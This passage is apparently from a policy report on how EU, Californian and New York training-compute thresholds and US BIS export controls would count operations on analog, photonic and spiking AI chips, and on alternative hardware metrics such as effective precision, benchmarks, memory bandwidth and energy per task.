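The EU's definition covers any operation "involving" floating-point numbers, so an operation needs only a loose connection to them. A developer normally writes a training program that multiplies matrices of floating-point numbers, and the analog array does that multiplication approximately. IBM's chip converts each reading into a 16-bit floating-point number. Lightmatter's photonic processor fits the definition even more easily because it uses a block floating-point format.

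Article 51 also refers to the amount of *computation* used for training, measured in floating-point operations. A unit doesn't have to describe the physical process being measured. Engineers rate electric motors in horsepower, and a regulator could likewise express analog computation as the number of floating-point operations that would do the same work.

The Commission's guidelines support this approach. As a general rule, providers should account for "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The hardware formula applies to "GPUs or other hardware units", and the Commission counts all operations equally whatever their floating-point precision, so a low effective number of bits is no reason to discount an analog chip's operations. The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to apply the Act, but the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret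 it.

The purpose of the thresholds also supports counting non-digital operations. The EU uses training compute as a sign that a model may have high-impact capabilities, and computing a model's weighted sums with electric currents doesn't make it less capable. California's law also requires that it be construed "liberally" to achieve its purposes.

The EU's definition includes assignments, so a possible compromise is to count only the values that enter and leave the array. A 256 × 256 array does the work of 131,072 operations in one reading, while only 512 values pass through its converters. Counting only those values would reduce the analog part of the 2.4 × 10²⁵ model from 2.28 × 10²⁵ to about 9 × 10²². However, the count would then depend on the size of the array, and a developer could lower it just by using larger arrays.

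The case for counting analog operations in full is stronger in the EU, because the text allows it and the alternative defeats the purpose of the threshold. The question is closer in California and New York, whose definitions refer directly to integer or floating-point operations. To count analog operations in full there, a court would have to accept that the program's instructions, not the physics of the chip, determine the type of operation.

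The dispute would also matter more in those two states than in the EU, because they make the number of operations part of the definition of a frontier model. In the EU, exceeding 10²⁵ only creates a presumption. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) says a provider can contest it with evidence about the model's capabilities. The Commission can also act on a model below the threshold. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, it can designate a model as having systemic risk based on criteria such as the number of parameters and the size of the dataset. For the 400-billion-parameter model, both would be the same on any hardware.

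A provider whose two totals fall on either side of the threshold could report both and explain the difference. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the deadline for notifying the Commission as two weeks after a model meets the threshold, which leaves little time to decide afterwards how to count the operations.

### Spiking models trained on graphics processors

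Training a spiking model on ordinary graphics processors creates no legal problem, because the processors represent spikes and running values as conventional numbers and therefore perform integer or floating-point operations. The developer can use the hardware formula with the manufacturer's peak rate.

The 6 × P × D formula is harder to apply to a spiking network, which may process each token over several time steps. If the full calculation is repeated at each of four steps, training takes about 24 operations per parameter for each token instead of six. The 400-billion-parameter model would then take 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold in California and New York.

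Sparsity can instead lower the total, but only if the hardware skips operations for silent neurons. A graphics processor often multiplies by their zeros, and those multiplications count because the processor performs them. If a spiking processor trained the same four-step model and skipped 90% of the operations, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁴, slightly below the EU threshold. This reduction would come from doing less work, whereas the one in the analog example comes from a narrow definition of an operation.

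For example, the larger SpikingBrain model has 76 billion parameters. Even if its developers had trained it from scratch on 10 trillion tokens and used every parameter for each token, the formula would give about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the EU threshold. Multiple time steps could raise that figure.

### Repeating noisy operations

An analog chip can reduce random noise by averaging repeated readings. Four readings halve the noise, and sixteen reduce it to a quarter. If each reading counts separately, the total in the 95% analog example rises from 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to about 9.2 × 10²⁵ with four readings and 3.7 × 10²⁶ with sixteen. The last figure exceeds every threshold in the table, although the model has the same parameters and training data.

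The Commission's general rule could support counting the repeats, because more accurate readings may lead to a better model. But the Commission excludes "recomputation of activations to save memory", in which a program deletes intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculates them for the backward pass. This extra work does not improve the model. Averaging readings similarly makes up for a hardware limitation.

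It is better to count a completed multiplication once, however many readings it takes. This agrees with the 6 × P × D formula and with the treatment of digital multipliers, whose internal steps nobody counts separately. A developer using the hardware formula can get the same result by basing the peak rate on completed multiplications. But if the training algorithm calls for several passes over the same data, each pass is separate work and should count.

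### Training without backpropagation

Backpropagation, the usual way of training a neural network, requires the chip to pass errors back through every layer with some precision. This is difficult for a physical system whose behaviour differs slightly from its mathematical model, so researchers have developed other training methods. The Commission's formula for counting passes assumes that training uses forward and backward passes, which the Commission describes as the basis of essentially all general-purpose models today. Any computation that contributes directly to changing a model's parameters still counts, but the guidelines don't explain how to count it when there is no backward pass.

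One alternative to backpropagation changes the weights slightly at random, runs the network again and keeps the changes that reduce the error. Its operations are simple to count because it uses only forward passes, which take two operations per parameter for each token, but it may need many passes. With 100 passes for each batch of data, training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes 200 × P × D operations, about 33 times as many as backpropagation. A developer using this method could therefore exceed a legal threshold with a much less capable model.

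Operations are harder to count in equilibrium propagation because the physical circuit, like the Peking University solver, reaches its answer by settling into a stable state, not by carrying out a fixed list of multiplications. The circuit first settles in response to the input. The chip then pushes the outputs slightly towards the correct answer and lets the circuit settle again. The difference between the two states shows how to change each weight.

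If each settling counts as one forward pass, the two settlings take four operations per parameter and the weight change takes two, so the total happens to be 6 × P × D again. But a digital computer would have to simulate each settling in many small steps. With a hypothetical 100 steps per settling, the equivalent work is 402 × P × D. For the 400-billion-parameter model, the first method gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations and the second gives 1.6 × 10²⁷.

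The lower figure is a better sign of capability because it grows with the size of the model and its data and doesn't depend on how inefficiently a digital computer simulates the circuit. But the laws don't clearly require the lower figure, so a developer using this method would have good reason to ask the regulator which one applies before training a large model.

### How close current hardware is

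Most of the demonstrations described so far used non-digital or spiking chips to run models, not to train them. The main exception was a very small network trained on SpiNNaker2.

Optical hardware has helped train larger models. Direct feedback alignment multiplies the output error by fixed random matrices and sends the results directly to each layer, instead of passing the error back one layer at a time. Light scattering through a suitable material can do this multiplication. In 2024, Ziao Wang and colleagues, several of them at the French company LightOn, reported training models with more than a billion parameters this way. Digital processors still handled the forward pass and the weight changes, which make up about four of the usual six operations per parameter per token, so leaving the optical operations out of the count would not have changed the total very much.

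A billion-parameter model is also far too small to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold. By the usual formula, it would need about 1.7 quadrillion training tokens, more than 40 times the 36 trillion in the Commission's largest example.

Training a large model with 10²⁵ operations in 100 days would take about 17,700 of Lightmatter's processors at their full rate of 65.5 TOPS, or nearly 1.8 million if slow weight loading held them to 1% of that rate. Hala Point would need more than 400 years at its full rate to perform the same number of operations. These estimates assume that the hardware could train the model accurately, which is harder than running it.

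### Training data from analog inference chips

Analog chips could add to a model's training compute sooner by generating its training data than by training the model, because analog inference chips already run forward passes. Many developers train models partly on synthetic data, which other models produce. If that data isn't public, the Commission counts the forward passes that generated it toward training compute, including those for samples the developer discarded.

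Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model on analog chips generates 10 trillion tokens, and a developer keeps the best tenth for training. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the tokens takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer then trains a 100-billion-parameter model on digital chips, using 10 trillion tokens that include the synthetic ones, which takes another 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The total is 1.4 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold, but it would fall below the threshold if the analog operations were not counted.

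California and New York mention fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and the developer adjusts its weights to favour those that score well. If analog chips produced the answers and digital chips made every change to the weights, the developer would have to decide whether the analog operations count in these states too.

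## Metrics that could cover every kind of hardware

Export rules and training-compute laws both depend on counting operations, which is difficult when the arithmetic isn't digital. A metric that worked for any hardware would avoid this problem. Researchers and policy analysts have suggested measuring speed on standard AI tasks, memory bandwidth and energy use, but mostly to fix problems with digital chips.

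### What a control metric has to do

A metric for an export control should have five properties:

- An exporter can calculate it before the sale, preferably from the chip's specifications.
- The licensing agency can check the result.
- A maker can't lower it much without making the chip less useful.
- It rises and falls with the chip's performance on AI work.
- It gives comparable results for chips that compute in different ways.

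A metric should be easy to determine and should reflect a chip's useful performance, but these goals often conflict. A chip's theoretical peak speed is easy to calculate but may be far from its actual speed. Speed on a language model matters more to a buyer, but nobody can measure it until the maker has built the chip and written software for it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three common reasons for regulating computing power. It is detectable, because training needs large facilities that use a lot of electricity; excludable, because governments can restrict access to chips; and quantifiable, because regulators can count floating-point operations. Non-digital chips mainly weaken the third reason, although a very efficient chip would also be harder to detect by its power use.

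A regulator also has to decide which AI tasks matter, since a chip can be good at running models and poor at training them. CNAS, a Washington think tank, urged BIS in its *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024) to adopt an explicit strategy for its controls. Without one, it is hard to say which kind of performance a metric should measure.

Few of these proposals consider non-digital chips. Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor and control AI hardware but doesn't systematically address neuromorphic, quantum or optical designs. In comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, the US chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), gave graphics processors, general-purpose processors and application-specific chips as examples of AI accelerators. Analog chip engineers have studied precision closely, but usually to design better circuits.

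Three hypothetical chips from the earlier calculations show how the candidates differ:

- The in-memory chip performs 250 TOPS on 8-bit inputs, for a TPP of 2,000, or 1,500 at its effective precision of 6 bits.
- The photonic chip multiplies by a 174 × 174 matrix 10 billion times a second, for a TPP of 4,844.
- The spiking chip has 1 million neurons with 128 connections each, and a TPP of about 2.

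### What TPP leaves out

TPP is easy to calculate for a digital chip but is a poor guide to how fast the chip runs a language model. Nvidia's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's TPP, yet ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports that the H20 can produce 20% more tokens a second than the H100, with 25% less delay between tokens when it serves few users at once. The H20 has more memory and higher memory bandwidth, and a chip serving few users spends much of its time waiting for weights from memory.

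The H100 and H200 are an even clearer example. According to IFP, a US think tank, both contain the same logic die, but the H200 has more advanced high-bandwidth memory, in six stacks instead of five. It therefore runs models faster with the same arithmetic units. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls computational operations "only half the story" for this reason.

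Fixed thresholds also encourage makers to design chips just below them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises the 2022 controls for relying too much on static criteria, which allowed simple workarounds.

There is still a good argument for a simple count. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for pausing dangerous AI development, recommends FLOP and FLOP per second as the main triggers and keeps more detailed measures for secondary checks, because they are complex and variable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also favours compute as an initial filter, but warns that it is unclear how to measure FLOP for different types of system. Both papers concern thresholds for AI models or training, but the same reasoning applies to chips.

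### A fixed multiplier of 8

BIS could restore the 2022 analog clause, which multiplied an analog chip's TOPS by 8 regardless of its precision. Exporters could calculate the result from a datasheet. It would be 2,000 for the in-memory chip, 4,844 for the photonic chip and 2 for the spiking chip.

These scores match the TPPs because all three chips have nominal 8-bit operands. For chips with other operand widths, the fixed multiplier of 8 would create an incentive to change precision. Lightmatter's processor, with 65.5 TOPS at 16 bits, would score 524 instead of its TPP of 1,048. A 4-bit analog chip with 1,000 TOPS would score 8,000 instead of its TPP of 4,000. BIS could remove the advantage for wider formats by multiplying by 8 or the nominal operand width, whichever is larger.

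Even a fixed multiplier can be misapplied. *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* (Gupta and Reddie, 2023) gave the 2022 analog threshold as 38,400 TOPS, which is 4,800 × 8. But BIS multiplied the chip's rate by 8 and compared the result with 4,800, so an analog chip reached the limit at 600 TOPS. Publishing the analog threshold in TOPS would have prevented this mistake.

More seriously, the multiplier replaces only the bit length, so BIS would still have to decide whether light passing through a fixed mask counts as multiplication and whether each partial step in an analog array counts as an operation.

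### Digital-equivalent operations at effective precision

Another hypothetical option is to treat an analog chip's operations as those of a digital chip that makes equally large errors. A laboratory would run a prescribed set of weighted sums, measure the error and convert it to an effective number of bits. The exporter would use that number as the bit length.

Measuring precision this way has good engineering support. *Fundamental Limits on Energy-Delay-Accuracy of In-memory Architectures in Inference Applications* (2020) shows that the signal-to-noise ratio of the analog core, called the compute SNR, limits the accuracy of an in-memory chip. Wider inputs or better converters can bring accuracy closer to that limit but not past it.

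Converter resolution is a much weaker guide, because a regulator who ranked designs by it could put the less accurate one first. *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) models a weighted sum of 256 one-bit values. Choosing the converter's range and steps more carefully than earlier methods did improved the compute SNR by 6 decibels, or about one effective bit, with a converter that used 3 fewer bits.

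The difficulty is choosing which error to measure. *An 818-TOPS/W CSNR-31dB SQNR-45dB 10-bit Capacitor-Reconfiguring Computing-in-Memory Macro with Software-Analog Co-Design* (2023) describes an experimental array with at least four candidate bit lengths. Its designers call it a 10-bit design, but its inputs and weights are 6 bits wide. The usual converter formula gives 7.2 bits from its 45-decibel signal-to-noise ratio, which counts only rounding error, and 4.9 bits from its 31-decibel compute signal-to-noise ratio.

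The designers also compare chips by a score that grows exponentially with the number of effective bits. This score weights 7.2 bits about five times as heavily as 4.9 bits, whereas the TPP formula weights them only 48% more heavily. Neither weighting is obviously right for AI work.

The 818 TOPS per watt in the title is "normalized to 1-b", which usually means multiplying the rate by the bit widths of the input and the weight. This would raise the in-memory chip's figure from 250 TOPS to 250 × 8 × 8 = 16,000 TOPS. *Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures* (2023) avoids such figures because they distort comparisons between designs. It also compares only chips whose makers reported results with the same share of zeros in the data, because that share affects the results.

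The in-memory chip scores 1,500 when the calculation uses effective precision. The spiking chip's score stays at 2 because it is digital. The photonic chip's effective precision would have to be measured, and its score would fall below 4,800 if it had fewer than about 7.9 effective bits.

Measured precision would be a poor basis for a control, since IBM's chip was nearly as accurate as software despite scoring low on it. A maker could also lower a chip's score by shipping it badly calibrated, and the buyer could then restore its performance by recalibrating it.

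### Speed on standard AI workloads

Gupta and Reddie proposed requiring companies to submit competitive results to MLPerf before they could obtain export licences. MLPerf is a family of benchmarks in which companies run the same reference models on different hardware and software. A version for all hardware would set a task and a minimum accuracy, and let the maker choose how the chip performs the task. Noise would matter only if it made the chip fall below the minimum accuracy.

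Gupta and Reddie also recommended using the roofline model to justify thresholds. It estimates a chip's speed from two limits, its peak arithmetic rate and the rate at which memory can supply data. For example, a hypothetical digital chip has a peak of 600 TOPS at 8 bits and a memory bandwidth of 3,000 gigabytes a second. When it serves one user, it uses each one-byte weight it reads for one multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations. The chip can therefore perform at most 6 TOPS, or 1% of its peak. If it processes 100 tokens with each weight it reads, it can reach its peak of 600 TOPS.

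The same method works for the photonic chip if the rate of loading weights replaces memory bandwidth. The chip loads 30,276 weights every 10 microseconds, or about 3 billion a second, so it can perform at most 0.006 TOPS for one user. This is a thousandth of the digital chip's rate, although the photonic chip's TPP of 4,844 is slightly higher than the digital chip's 4,800.

Workload tests reveal differences in useful speed much better than TPP does. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends combining benchmarks of whole models with roofline analysis and small tests of individual functions, because software may not be able to use all the performance in a chip's specifications.

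Companies normally submit to MLPerf to show how fast their chips are, but if a government used the benchmark for export control, exporters would benefit from slow results. A maker could test a chip with unfinished software and release faster software after the sale. Requiring "competitive" entries would help with established products, but BIS might have no similar chip to compare with a new photonic design.

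The choice of task can also favour one kind of hardware. Gupta and Reddie explain that convolutional networks, often used for images, perform many operations on each piece of data, while transformers, the usual design for language models, depend more on memory bandwidth. A chip might also fail a test only because nobody has adapted the model to it, which is a common problem for spiking processors. Gupta and Reddie suggest updating thresholds every two years and reconsidering the metrics themselves every five.

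The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already requires some testing. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an independent US laboratory must review each shipment before an exporter can use the more favourable policy for China and Macau. The laboratory can test a sample it selects, but it must conduct the tests in the United States and can't have a financial stake in any party to the transaction. It confirms specifications such as TPP and memory bandwidth, but not speed on an AI model.

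### Memory bandwidth and capacity

The January 2026 policy, which limits TPP to 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth to 6,500 gigabytes a second, is also the best existing example of a two-part metric. The bandwidth limit addresses part of the problem with the H20 and H200, whose memory makes them faster than you would expect from their TPP.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts traffic between a chip and its DRAM, whether or not the memory is in the same package. It excludes traffic to remote memory that the exporter has already included in the chip's interconnect bandwidth, which applicants must report but the policy does not limit. If the exporter counts optical links to remote memory as interconnect, a chip with 6,000 gigabytes a second of local DRAM bandwidth and another 2,000 over those links would be under the DRAM bandwidth limit, though BIS could still deny the application.

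The January limit on DRAM bandwidth means much less for a chip that computes where it stores its weights. Once an in-memory chip holds a whole model, it doesn't have to fetch the weights again, so its DRAM bandwidth could be close to zero. The same is true of some digital chips, such as IBM's NorthPole, which keeps a model's weights in memory on the chip. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) gives NorthPole's internal bandwidth as 13 terabytes a second per card. That is twice the January limit, but the limit doesn't apply to it because it isn't DRAM bandwidth.

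BIS could instead count the weights that an array uses internally. But every multiply-accumulate uses a weight, so the in-memory chip, with 125 trillion multiply-accumulates a second and 8-bit weights, would have a bandwidth of 125,000 gigabytes a second. That is about 19 times the January limit, even though the chip's TPP is only 2,000. Counting them this way would also bring back the problem of counting analog operations.

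Memory capacity is easier to measure. The photonic chip holds 30,276 weights at a time and the spiking chip 128 million, so ranking them by capacity reverses their order under TPP. Neither ranking shows how well they run a large model, because the photonic chip has to keep loading weights and the spiking chip is slow. Capacity works better as a second condition, since a chip that holds few weights and replaces them slowly is unlikely to be useful for large models.

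Another part of the January policy limits supply regardless of how a chip computes. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the total shipped to US customers for use in the United States. Both totals are for the same product, so its bit length cancels out and the limit is half the number of units shipped to those customers. A photonic chipmaker that had shipped 1,000 units to US customers could export up to 500, and one with no US customers could export none. This limit doesn't require measuring each chip's performance, but it applies only after BIS has decided that the product needs a licence.

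A cap on a country's total computing power would need a common unit. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes a letter in which John Moolenaar proposed limiting China's total AI computing capacity to 10% of the US total, taking memory and network bandwidth into account. To include analog or photonic chips, officials would have to convert those chips' performance into the unit they used for digital ones.

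### Energy for a set task

Kashif and colleagues argue that FLOP thresholds don't suit neuromorphic hardware. They suggest requiring makers of accelerators for edge devices to publish how much energy their chips use per output on a standard benchmark. They proposed this for AI regulation in general, not as an export threshold. A laboratory could measure almost any chip this way without counting its operations.

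But energy per output measures efficiency, not computing power. The paper reports that Loihi 2 needs about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules for graphics processors of similar accuracy. An export control on the most efficient chips could therefore restrict Loihi 2, whose TPP is about 5, while exempting a graphics processor thousands of times as powerful.

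To calculate a chip's speed from its efficiency, a regulator would have to multiply by the chip's power, and a direct speed test gives the same information. In a comparison that Kashif and colleagues cite, each NorthPole card produced about 42 tokens per joule and used 42 watts, or 1,772 tokens a second. An Nvidia H100 produced 0.58 tokens per joule at 700 watts, or 406 tokens a second.

This comparison also depends heavily on the test conditions. The H100 processed one request at a time, while the NorthPole system processed 28. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the H100 performed only about 2.4 trillion operations a second, around 0.25% of its peak at 16 bits. It would have been far more efficient processing more requests at once.

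NorthPole is also weaker evidence against counting operations than Kashif and colleagues suggest. It ran the model with 4-bit weights and activations, so its multiply-accumulates have a clear bit length. Each card performs about 5.3 trillion multiply-accumulates a second to produce 1,772 tokens a second. That speed is equivalent to a TPP of about 43, and the card's peak TPP would be higher.

The January policy already requires applicants to report a chip's peak power at its maximum TPP. BIS could use this figure to identify unusually efficient chips for closer review, without making efficiency a threshold.

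### Process node and transistor count

A metric for all chips could use the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, as the presumption for foundries does, instead of counting operations.

However, it would be a poor measure of non-digital performance. An ordinary phone processor could have far more transistors than the photonic chip, and photonic chipmakers could avoid the control with little sacrifice by using planar transistors.

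BIS already uses different physical features to define advanced-node chips of different types. Logic chips qualify by transistor type or process generation, one kind of flash memory by its number of layers, and DRAM by features such as cell area (Holland & Knight, 2024). BIS could add a physical test for photonic chips, perhaps based on the number of modulators and their maximum frequency. Those features would be easier to check than optical operations, but the test might also cover communications equipment.

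Physical warning signs can also fail when designers leave out the expected part. BIS's 2023 warning sign for foundries relied partly on high-bandwidth memory. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the sign would miss most general-purpose processors (CPUs) because they rarely have this memory. In-memory chips may not need this memory either.

### A functional definition and CSET's product review

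BIS could instead control any chip designed or marketed to train or run large AI models in data centres, however it computes. Officials would then review individual products and release those that didn't matter from the controls. This definition is hypothetical, but the SIA comments already describe accelerators by function, as chips whose logic is highly effective for AI training and inference.

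Kashif and colleagues recommend classifying architectures for AI regulation by how easily authorities can govern them, for example by whether the weights stay fixed, keep changing during use, or exist as analog states. This would help regulators decide which tests suit a particular chip, but it doesn't measure how powerful the chip is.

A broadly worded control can cover chips that regulators didn't mean to include. CSET reviewed more than 900 AI chip products and found that a few CPUs reached the 3A090 thresholds. Three Tachyum Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 appeared to need a full licence for China, and 13 Intel Xeon processors appeared eligible for the notification procedure. According to CSET, BIS probably didn't intend 3A090 to cover CPUs, because it listed them in 3A991.p but not among the chip types in 3A090.

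These CPUs had crossed the thresholds largely because their makers added circuits for multiplying matrices. CSET expected designers to make versions for China by disabling those circuits. Intel had already disabled a feature of this kind on its 2021 Alder Lake processors for other reasons, first in the chip's internal code and later permanently in the hardware. Under a purely functional definition, BIS would have to decide whether a CPU with the circuits disabled was still an AI chip.

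CSET also found that calculating performance can require subjective choices even for an ordinary digital chip. CPU makers rarely publish TOPS, so CSET multiplied the operations per core per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. A hypothetical CPU with 64 cores that each perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle would have a TPP of about 2,097 at a normal speed of 2 GHz and about 3,146 at a temporary boost speed of 3 GHz. Only the boost-speed figure exceeds the 2,400 threshold in 3A090.b.1, and BIS had not explained which speed to use.

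A functional definition can cover every kind of hardware, but it is the least predictable option. A company designing a chip wouldn't know whether the chip was controlled until BIS had reviewed it, and reviewing hundreds of products would take a lot of staff time. The standing committee of technical experts that Gupta and Reddie propose would help with unusual chips. BIS could also review fewer chips by exempting those whose arithmetic rate is below a low threshold.

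### The three chips compared

| Metric | In-memory chip | Photonic chip | Spiking chip | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier of 8 | 2,000 | 4,844 | 2 | Specifications |
| Effective precision | 1,500 | Unknown | 2 | Test for the analog and photonic chips |
| Speed on a standard AI task | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Test |
| DRAM bandwidth | Not stated, may be near zero | Not stated | Not stated | Specifications |
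| Weights held at once | Not stated | 30,276 | 128 million | Specifications |
| Energy for a set task | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Test |
| Process and transistor count | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Manufacturing data |
| Functional definition | Covered | Covered | Covered if meant for AI data centres | BIS review |

The in-memory chip's result depends most directly on the choice of metric. With a TPP of 2,000 and an applicable die area of 400 square millimetres, it has a performance density of 5.0 and falls under 3A090.b.2, but with a TPP of 1,500 it is outside the entry.

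The photonic chip is above 4,800 with a fixed multiplier, but a speed test could show that it is almost useless for running a large language model for a single user. The spiking chip is far below every arithmetic threshold but could attract attention under a capacity or energy metric. A functional definition could treat all three chips alike despite their very different speeds.

Because no candidate has all five properties, a combination would probably work better. BIS could use the fixed multiplier, or the nominal width if it is larger, to decide which chips deserve attention. The maker of a chip above the threshold could then apply for release by showing that the chip was much slower on a set of AI tasks than a digital chip at the threshold. The foundry presumption is similar, since a company can overcome it with specific evidence.

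In this system, physical limits would be better evidence than benchmark scores, because a poor score might only mean that the software is unfinished. A laboratory can check that a heater takes 10 microseconds to change a weight, and new software won't make the heater faster. The spiking chip wouldn't need testing, because its score of 2 would be far below the initial threshold.

### Writing the definition now or later

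The main argument for waiting is that these chips don't yet add much to anyone's supply of computing power. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the H200 at more than six times the processing power of the H20. BIS is willing to consider H200 exports to China, so restricting Lightmatter's much less powerful processor would have little effect by comparison.

An early definition can also describe the wrong technology, as 4A004's definitions of optical and neural computers show. Until a definition is written, BIS can send a letter to the maker of a worrying product. Waiting would spare small companies the cost of testing. Kashif and colleagues note that neuromorphic chips have small production runs and high engineering costs, and that local certification requirements would add to those costs.

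A moderately larger and faster circuit can quickly raise a photonic chip's TPP. BIS took a year to rewrite the 2022 rule, and Nvidia sold the A800 to Chinese customers in the meantime. Changing the definition after a non-digital chip goes on sale won't recover the units already abroad.

Future enforcement tools could also depend on the definition. Ansari describes proposals for circuits that count a chip's operations and stop it at a set limit. The review cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such hardware, and another 4 years to deploy it widely. If engineers design the counters only for digital instructions, they may have to develop new ones for photonic chips. Those counters would have to count the sets of inputs and multiply that number by the size of the circuit.

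BIS could clarify now whether analog and photonic units count towards TPP and which bit length to use, and leave workload tests until there are more chips to test. If BIS chose nominal operand widths, IBM's phase-change chip and Lightmatter's processor would both stay below the 3A090 thresholds. The clarification would mainly help companies still deciding what to put on their next chip.

Those companies can raise the issue by commenting on the November 2026 rule's changes, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is accepting comments on under docket BIS-2026-0628. Morrison Foerster gives the deadline as 19 January 2027 and recommends commenting on the 12 million threshold and how BIS adds up computing power. The question of how to add up computing power includes whether to count optical or analog operations.
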